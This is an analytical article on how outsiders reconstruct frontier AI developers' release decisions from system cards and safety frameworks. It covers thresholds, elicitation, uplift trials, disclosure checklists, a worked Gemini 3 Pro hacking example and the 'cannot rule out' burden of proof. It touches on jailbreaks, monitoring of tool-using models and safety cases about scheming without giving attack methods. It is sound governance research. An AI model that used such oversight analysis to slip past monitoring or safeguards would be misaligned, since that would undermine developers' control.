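# Reconstructing deployment decisions from published frontier model evaluation results

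## What do developers publish about a release, and what does it have to explain?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. When a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases one, it usually publishes a system card, which some developers call a model card or a safety report. The developer describes the tests it ran, the dangers it looked for and the safeguards it built, and concludes, openly or by implication, that releasing the model is acceptable. Reconstructing a deployment decision means working out, from public documents alone, how the developer got from the test results to that conclusion.

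*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document attached to a trained model that describes its intended uses and how its error rates differ between groups of people. A company thinking of buying a smile detector could then see whether it worked worse on older faces. The card helped people decide how to use a model, and developers were not expected to justify the release in it. By March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, these documents also covered dangers such as help with weapons and hacking. Cards for the largest models are now often more than a hundred pages long.

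Developers also keep editing system cards after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and amended its system card on 22 and 29 September, adding results on updated alignment tests and an appendix about a new product built on the model (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone tracing the release decision has to check which passages were in the card at release.

Part of the growth comes from a second kind of document, the safety framework, which is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it must do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level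 of capability. A developer with such a policy has to show, at each release, how the new model's capabilities compare with the levels in the policy. By 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, and EU and Californian law now build on them.

Frameworks change too. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. The February 2026 rewrite changed the policy's basic commitments by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was in preparation. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had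 a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, though OpenAI (2026) calls the older one the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

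### Thresholds and their names

The core of a framework is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new route without precedent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words and does not rank them. Its system cards call the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1. An older Anthropic label, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is still used for a set of safeguards.

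| Developer | Capability thresholds | What follows when a model reaches one | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1); novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | ASL-3 protections or better for the weapons thresholds; monitoring, security work and published risk analysis for the others | No fixed test score |
| OpenAI | High and Critical, each for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | "Indicative thresholds" on automated tests |
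| Google | Critical levels for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber, manipulation and machine-learning R&D; tracked levels for CBRN and for stealth | Safeguards and a residual risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels | "Alert thresholds" ahead of critical levels |

An alert threshold is set below a capability threshold to warn that a model may be getting close to it. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, Google must examine it more closely. If the results are reassuring, Google may raise the alert threshold.

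### From a score to a release

Seven steps lead from a test to a release: a test score, a judgment of capability, a comparison with a threshold, a designation, safeguards, an estimate of residual risk, and the decision itself. For example, the developer of an invented model, Heron, worries that the model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon.

The developer gives Heron 100 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. It answers 50 correctly and refuses 15 others because they sound dangerous. The testers then switch to a version that does not refuse, give it search tools, let it try each question ten times and keep the best answer. The score rises to 70. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. A published score means little unless the developer explains how it was elicited, because 50 and 70 are both true results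 for Heron. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with a version that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later extract. Developers do not always meet their own standards. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, in an October 2024 review of the first year under its own policy, that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

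A score of 70 on written questions is only a proxy for how much Heron helps a real person, so the developer runs a trial. One group of volunteers plans a ten-step laboratory procedure using only web search and gets three steps right on average. A second group also has Heron and averages five. The difference of two steps is Heron's uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it.

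Uplift depends on the baseline, and the companies choose different ones. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model against the tools available in 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Heron's comparison group had used a 2023 chatbot and got four steps right, the uplift would have been one step instead of two.

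The developer now has to compare this evidence with its thresholds. Heron's 70 is above the alert threshold, which the developer had set at 60, but the capability threshold is defined in words rather than as a score. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats, and the policy has no rule for deciding whether five steps out of ten is "meaningful". OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. In its governance framework, it adds that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

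Heron's developer then decides on a designation. It may conclude that the model is below the threshold, that it is above, or that the evidence cannot settle the matter. In the last case, the developer may treat Heron as above the threshold to be safe. OpenAI has published examples of the first two outcomes. In April 2025, it announced that its models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category (OpenAI, 2025). In September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Suppose that Heron's developer is unsure and treats the model as above the threshold.

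A designation triggers safeguards but does not forbid release. OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it as Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists protections including stricter isolation during internal use, training against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and monitoring of the model's actions when it uses tools. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to map each route to severe harm to particular safeguards, then choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach. Heron's developer builds a filter that blocks 98 of 100 test requests for weapons help.

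The 98% figure is not enough to determine how much risk remains. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, a person who rephrases the request 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes accounts after five attempts, and the person cannot open another, the chance falls to about 10%. The remaining risk also depends on how many people try and what they could do with an answer, which tests of the filter don't measure. Google's list of relevant factors includes the scale of the deployment, past misuse, and whether comparable models from other companies are already public with weaker safeguards. That last factor can lower the estimated risk without any change to the model or its protections, so a reader needs to know whether a developer relied on it.

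For models at a critical level, Google adds a safety case to this assessment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, whose rigour AI developers have not yet matched. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" for the company's training runs.

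The public criteria are least specific about the release decision itself, so two careful readers could agree on every number about Heron and still disagree about releasing it. The criteria don't settle whether a 10% chance per determined attacker is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google requires the risk to be at an "acceptable level" and wants its safeguards to balance safety with innovation. Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The review predates the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies, but the wording quoted above has the same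 weakness.

### Who decides, and what becomes public

At OpenAI, one group judges a model's capabilities and another decides whether to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and, where a model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report. It determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, as it did for o3, and recommends for or against deployment. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Stelling and colleagues also quote provisions that allow the leadership to decide without the group's participation and the board to reverse a decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind this process in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

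Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk relatively small.

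Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify, and its published description of its governance structure is one short paragraph on reviews and escalation. Amazon is more specific about who must be told of a problem. In the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Amazon's testers must report any result above its critical threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

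The companies publish much less of this than they write down. OpenAI commits to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where it considers them necessary. It also documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but in internal records, and employees may ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra, for example, covers the designation and the new protections, and acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It gives no estimate of residual risk, does not say who approved the release, and refers readers to the full system card for more. Google's disclosure provisions mainly concern informing governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

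Anthropic publishes a system card with a release and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models. It commits to explaining in the Risk Report whether and why the benefits justify the risks, so the fullest statement of its reasoning may come out months after the release. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and the public version must note each redaction. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if its public readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. It must send such a report to an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Trust asks for a review.

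## How do outsiders trace a test result to a release conclusion?

An outsider has to rebuild the developer's reasoning from the system card, the safety framework in force on the release date, and earlier cards from the same developer. The few researchers and watchdogs who do this read the documents claim by claim, ask what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, compare new cards with old ones, and score reports against checklists.

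### Reading claim by claim

The reader starts from a conclusion, such as "this model is below the threshold", and works backwards, checking what supports each step. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) lists the information a reader needs to do this. The developer should specify which version of the model it tested, what ability it measured and how, and which threshold or decision rule made the result matter. It should also describe the safeguards that followed, the risk that remained and the process that approved the release.

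A reader can then mark each link *stated* if the developer gives the reason, *inferable* if the reader can work it out from published material by adding an assumption, and *unexplained* otherwise. If the developer of Heron, the invented model, published its filter's failure rate and its limit on attempts, a reader could infer the 10% chance of a successful attack. The step from 10% to "acceptable" would still be unexplained. The marks record only what the developer published, which may include bad reasons and leave out excellent internal evidence.

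Samadi compared eight public documents: OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, two documents on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's safety report on Muse Spark. Samadi found the Claude 4 and Muse Spark documents strongest. Anthropic had made its uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 part of the decision, and Meta had separated the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI described dangers frankly but gave no fixed thresholds. OpenAI's published overall rating for GPT-4o was "medium" because of the persuasion category alone, and Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the tests behind it. All four companies left similar gaps, including in what they reported about the prompts and tools used in testing, how they had set their thresholds, and what they monitored after release.

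Samadi gives these judgments in prose and doesn't score each document, so a second reader can't easily check whether they would sort the documents the same way. A close reader can find a missing step, but can find a badly run test only if the developer has published enough detail.

### Asking what would have changed the conclusion

If a developer would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests had shown, the tests did not support it. The reader therefore looks for a result that would have changed the conclusion. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman checked one company after another this way on AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, and on a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined their tests for dangerous capabilities. The criticisms of particular models, such as OpenAI's o3, were often that the company had not explained why high scores were compatible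 with a reassuring conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman asked companies to publish how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". According to a notice on the site, AI Lab Watch was last maintained in September 2025.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, searched three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 for concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion, and found none. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results to assign a higher or lower risk level.

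A developer may have such conditions but keep them internal, as OpenAI does with its "indicative thresholds". There are also good reasons not to set a rigid cut-off, since the science is young and several weak tests together may provide better evidence than one strong test. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers publish in advance a set of results that would indicate substantially higher risk, without committing to act if those results occur.

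In a comment on the same article, Stein-Perlman doubts that test results affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether this is true, but if it is, they could reconstruct the published argument perfectly and still miss the real reason for the release.

### Comparing a card with its predecessor

Comparing two cards from the same developer shows which tests, thresholds and caveats have been added or dropped. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied a 24-item checklist on training data and computing power to successive releases of language models, and recorded 28 gains and 38 losses over 24 comparisons. Total scores can hide these changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, for example, but OLMo 3 had lost three items and gained three others.

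Safety frameworks need the same treatment. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, released in August, had no specific capability thresholds. A reader with only the final version would have had no thresholds to compare Grok 4 with. Changes can also be easy to miss. Google published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and the latest was the only one without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

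A developer may have deleted a passage because it moved the text to another document, replaced a test that had become too easy, or stopped doing something it used to do. *What Carries Forward?* likewise notes that its 38 losses do not establish that any underlying practice changed. An outsider can use the comparison to ask the developer a precise question, but usually not to answer it.

### Scoring reports against a checklist

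Checklists let several people read many documents in the same way. The most detailed one for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting outside experts. It covers written tests of chemical and biological knowledge and grew out of a 2024 checklist by Luca Righetti, a co-author of the paper. An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and nothing for the rest.

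Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, used its grades in their October 2025 comparison of OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one biology test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's best was 5 of 19.

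The companies left out different things. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, so each company could have improved by copying the others. No company met the other seven, which included providing sample questions, fully describing elicitation, and stating the conditions that would have led to a different conclusion.

An omission can change what a reader believes about a model. On a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was unpublished when OpenAI released its card, but readers still needed a warning that the easier format might hide an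 improvement.

The comparison covers three reports from one season and excludes uplift trials and expert red-teaming, which often come closer than written questions to measuring real help. Its authors had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

The research group SaferAI scores the frameworks themselves. Its reviewers, Stelling and colleagues, rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would get 54%. The reviewers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because outsiders cannot predict a decision from the first. The ratings therefore help outsiders find where a policy leaves the developer free to decide either way. They don't show how a company treated a particular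 model, and the reviewers warn that a company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. Rankings also depend on what the raters count. SaferAI put Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The newsletter Free Systems has tried to make the cards easier to compare. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, and condensed the main results into a set of trading cards. The online collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers. Readers can easily see where one company reports a kind of test and another does not, but the collection is less useful for following an argument, because each card has room for only a few scores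 and a short description. Campsie and colleagues also found that companies often run the same benchmark with different tools or settings, so their scores may not be comparable. They recommend the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz for full readings, though his analyses of a single card can be as long as a book.

Most checklists measure disclosure, so a report can score highly even if its argument is bad. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) say this explicitly in *Audit Cards*. They graded 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information, and a developer that reported and justified having no review process would get full marks for review. Suppose that Heron's developer published every detail of its trial and then concluded that there was no uplift, because volunteers with the model had completed only half of the steps. The disclosure would be excellent, but the conclusion would not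 follow, since volunteers without the model had completed even fewer. Unlike most checklists, STREAM also checks whether a report connects its conclusions to evidence. Whether that evidence is strong enough is a separate question, and answering it requires taking a single claim and trying to derive it from the reported evidence.

### A worked example: the hacking tests for Gemini 3 Pro

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Samadi considers its documentation strong when read together, and it contains enough figures to follow one claim from start to finish, about Google's critical capability level for hacking, Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model met the alert threshold but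 did not reach the critical level.

Google DeepMind used two sets of challenges. The older set has 50, of which 12 are hard, and each tests one skill, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The newer set has 13, and each simulates a whole attack, from scouting a network to breaking into it in several stages. The model could run commands and scripts and search the web. It had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough to count the challenge as solved. It solved 11 of the 12 older hard challenges and none of the 13 newer ones from end to end. In two of the 11, it had found an unintended shortcut, but Google DeepMind counted them because experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have succeeded without the shortcut.

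| Link | What Google published | Mark | Result that would have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From test to score | Both scores, the tools and the number of attempts; the newer results are preliminary | Stated | Not applicable |
| From score to uplift | The skills stand in for the cost of real attacks, with no conversion from one to the other | Unexplained | None given |
| From score to alert threshold | The model met it; no figure for the threshold | Inferable | Perhaps 3 of 12 or fewer on the older set |
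| Evidence for "not reached" | 0 of 13 on the newer set | Stated | Some score above 0 of 13 |
| Why that evidence is enough | Experts reviewed the results and allowed a safety margin | Unexplained | None given |
| From "not reached" to acceptable risk | A rule in the framework | Stated | A finding that the model had reached a critical level |
| From safeguards to remaining risk | Safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk; no estimate | Unexplained | None given |
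| From acceptable risk to launch | Approval through internal processes | Unexplained | None given |

The entry for the alert threshold comes from an older document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reports that an earlier model had solved 4 of the same 12 hard challenges and had already met the threshold, so the threshold was presumably no higher than 4. This assumes that the older set alone determined the alert and that Google left the threshold unchanged when it revised its framework in September, neither of which Google has confirmed.

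The August card also includes a second set of hacking tests, which is missing from the November report. Deep Think had solved 3 of its 13 hard challenges (a different 13 from the newer set above). Google DeepMind retired the set because it "add[s] little signal" to the main benchmark. That may be true, but Deep Think had failed ten of the hard challenges, so the set could still have shown improvement, and Google DeepMind published no analysis of how closely the two sets agree. The November results also omit a separate critical level for autonomous hacking that appears in the August card.

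The link from scores to uplift matters most, because Google defines its critical level by harm, not by challenges solved. To estimate how much cheaper AI would make an attack, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, asked one or two experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could automate. The November report contains neither those estimates nor the saving that would count as "sufficient uplift", so a reader can't tell whether solving 11 out of 12 challenges means an attack becomes 5% or 50% cheaper.

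Google DeepMind did not publish a score that would have reversed its conclusion of "not reached". The model was one success short of a perfect score on the older set, but one more success there would presumably not have changed the conclusion, which rested on the newer set. A score above zero on the newer set might have changed it, but Google DeepMind does not specify how many successes out of 13 that would have taken.

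The zero is evidence about the set as a whole. If the model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt at every challenge, and each challenge in the newer set also got 75 attempts, the probability of no successes would be less than one in 10,000. The evidence is much weaker for any single challenge, because a model with that same 1% chance would fail all 75 attempts about 47% of the time. Outside testers also found that the model did better on easy tasks than on hard ones, which Google DeepMind considered consistent with its own results.

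But solving a challenge "end to end" is a demanding test for a level defined by uplift. A model that completed four of an attack's five stages would score zero, the same as a model that failed at the first. An attacker who could handle the fifth stage would get a great deal of help from the first model and almost none from the second. Google DeepMind did not publish how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each attack. The zero is good evidence that the model could not carry out these attacks alone with the tools it had, but much weaker evidence that it could not substantially help a person do so. "Not reached" may still have been correct, but an outsider can't derive it from the two scores.

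The next link is much firmer because, under its framework at the time, Google considered the severe risk from any model below every critical level acceptable. Once the experts had decided that the model had not reached any of these levels, Google did not have to estimate the residual risk, though it kept its hacking safeguards in place as a precaution. If the model had reached one, Google could still have released it, but only after writing and reviewing a safety case.

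The launch itself also needed approval, which Google DeepMind attributes only to Google's "internal decision making processes". In the August card, it had named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions. The November report is a narrower kind of document, so the omission may mean little. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that expert reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5.

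Evaluators with inside access can see more than outsiders. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could publish without their approval. Readers of the report still depend on what METR included. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

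## What does "cannot rule out" mean as a rule for deciding?

A developer that compares a model with a capability threshold can reach three conclusions. It can rule the model in, meaning the model has crossed the threshold. It can rule the model out, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro and hacking. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, the developer "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold.

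A developer either applies the stronger safeguards or doesn't, so its policy needs a default for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. For example, nobody knows whether the uplift that volunteers got from Heron, the invented model, counts as meaningful help with a weapon. If safeguards apply only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, Heron is released without its filter. A "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that the capability is absent, so the same evidence leads to Heron being released with the filter.

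### How three companies word the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states the rule most clearly. It required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold and, if Anthropic could not, to "act as though the model has surpassed" it. To show this, Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it had considered the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

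A failure on any of the four would trigger the safeguards, so a weak model could be subject to them because its developer had tested it badly. That gives developers a reason to improve their tests. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Acting as though a model had crossed a threshold meant applying the ASL-3 safeguards and confirming that the model did not need the next set, ASL-4. A developer that is unsure about one level therefore still has to rule out the next. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 but had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Ruling out the higher level can depend heavily on human judgment. In an outside review of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR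 found that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons rested mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic and technical guidance in red-teaming exercises.

Anthropic had introduced this burden of proof in October 2024. Until then, its policy had relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic decided that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. The 2026 rewrite still puts the burden on the developer, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For sabotage by AI systems, the argument can start simple but needs more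 support as the risk "becomes harder to rule out".

OpenAI's wording is looser. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users, and decided to treat it as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. Such evidence is also lacking for harmless products, so its absence alone doesn't explain the precaution. OpenAI also described the precaution as a choice, whereas Anthropic's policy required one when the company could not make the necessary showing. OpenAI came closer to Anthropic's wording in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

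When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it formally designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. It initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for weapons, but later decided that the model had not. Google DeepMind says its determinations include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and of its analysis of possible attacks, but it doesn't say how large the margin is. Google's label is more informative than OpenAI's "treat as High" because it describes the state of the evidence rather than only what the company did.

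Google DeepMind still sometimes words its conclusions according to the opposite default. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro concludes that the results "do not show evidence" that the model would give weapons-makers enough help to cause severe additional harm. That lack of evidence is not enough under a rule that requires a developer to show that the model would not give that much help. The report also contains positive evidence of a limit, since expert testers found that the model's answers lacked the detail and correct sequences of steps an attacker would need.

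### When precaution pays

The case for this default is that releasing a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards is usually far worse than applying them to a harmless one. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and L the expected loss if the developer releases such a model without those safeguards. Let r be the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost.

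Without the safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, it is C + p(1 − r)L, which is their cost plus the losses they fail to prevent. The safeguards are worth having when the second figure is smaller than the first, or:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose that the safeguards cost 1 unit, a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of 200 units, and they would prevent 80% of that loss. Then they are worth applying if the probability p that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/160, or about 0.6%. A developer who is 99% sure that the model is not dangerous should still apply them.

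"Rule out" now has a practical meaning. A developer has ruled a model out, for the purpose of choosing safeguards, when the evidence has pushed p below this cut-off. The cut-off depends on the other three numbers:

| Assumptions | C | L | r | Safeguards pay when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Safeguards that are easy to get round | 1 | 200 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
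| A much smaller potential loss | 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 6.3% |
| Very expensive safeguards | 40 | 200 | 0.8 | 25% |

C includes the legitimate work a precaution disrupts as well as the engineering. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to security. If a filter blocks vaccine researchers, the research lost counts toward C. If a precaution meant pausing a company's main project for a year, it would belong in the last row of the table or beyond it.

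Nobody knows these quantities precisely. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm highly uncertain and uses them only to indicate the order of magnitude. But the argument holds even if the estimates are far off. If the starting example overstated the loss fivefold, the cut-off would rise only to about 3%. Defining p by a threshold is a more serious simplification, because it assumes danger above the threshold and none below it, while real help to an attacker comes in degrees.

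The companies' wording doesn't set a probability below which a risk counts as ruled out. Anthropic's footnote refers to ruling out the risk "to our satisfaction", and Google's rule refers to the evidence and threat models the company has. One company might be satisfied at 5% and another at 0.1%, and both could honestly report that they had ruled out the risk.

### Why small tests rarely rule anything out

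If the cut-off is below 1%, a developer needs strong evidence to get under it, but tests of dangerous capabilities are often small. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in Google's newer hacking set. Suppose these were 13 independent draws from a large pool of similar challenges, and that the model could solve a share q of the pool. The chance of it failing all 13 is (1 − q)^13. If q were 5%, the model would score zero about half the time. The chance of a zero falls to 5% when q reaches about 21%, so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 21%.

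Giving the model more attempts at the same challenges would not help much, because the uncertainty is about how it would do on a fourteenth challenge. To lower the upper limit to 5%, the developer would need 59 different challenges with no successes, and to lower it to 1%, it would need 299.

The 21% is a limit on q, the share of challenges the model can solve, not on p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A model that can solve none of the challenges could still be over the threshold if it helped a person through most of an attack, and one that can solve 20% could be under it if the challenges were much easier than real attacks.

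To get from the test result to p, a developer must also judge how well a dangerous model would do on the test, and how likely this model was to be dangerous before the test. Suppose that a dangerous model, meaning one over the threshold, would solve 20% of such challenges, that any other model would solve none, and that the developer started with p at 20%. A dangerous model would score zero out of 13 about 5.5% of the time, so after seeing a zero the developer should lower p to about 1.4%. In the starting example, the safeguards would still be worth having at that level. If the developer had started with p at 5%, the same result would lower it to 0.3%, and the developer could rule out that the model is dangerous. Two developers with the same test result could therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

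All of this assumes that the test challenges are a random sample of what attackers would do, and they aren't. Designers choose tasks that they can build safely and grade reliably. Several may depend on the same skill, in which case the 13 provide less information than 13 independent challenges would. Attackers look for weak targets, use the model for the parts of an attack where it helps most, and do the rest themselves. The 21% accounts only for chance in which challenges were drawn, not for these differences between the test and real attacks. Adding more challenges of the same kind would lower the figure but wouldn't make the conclusion any safer.

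Developers can sometimes get round the problem by testing for something an attacker would need. If a weapon requires a certain kind of knowledge and the model clearly lacks it, the developer can stop there. Google DeepMind treats the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to automated AI research in its 2025 policy, which ruled out that capability if a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Such tests work well while models fail them, but a pass shows only that one obstacle is gone.

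### Objections to the rule

"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence at a particular time, and new evidence can resolve the doubt in either direction. After further analysis, Google moved Gemini 2.5 Deep Think down to "not reached". Less than four weeks after its August statement about Astra, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. When Anthropic announced its precautions for Claude Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. But if a developer never specifies what evidence would settle the matter, no result can prove the claim wrong, because the developer can always find some remaining doubt. Such a developer also has less reason to look for that evidence once the safeguards are in place.

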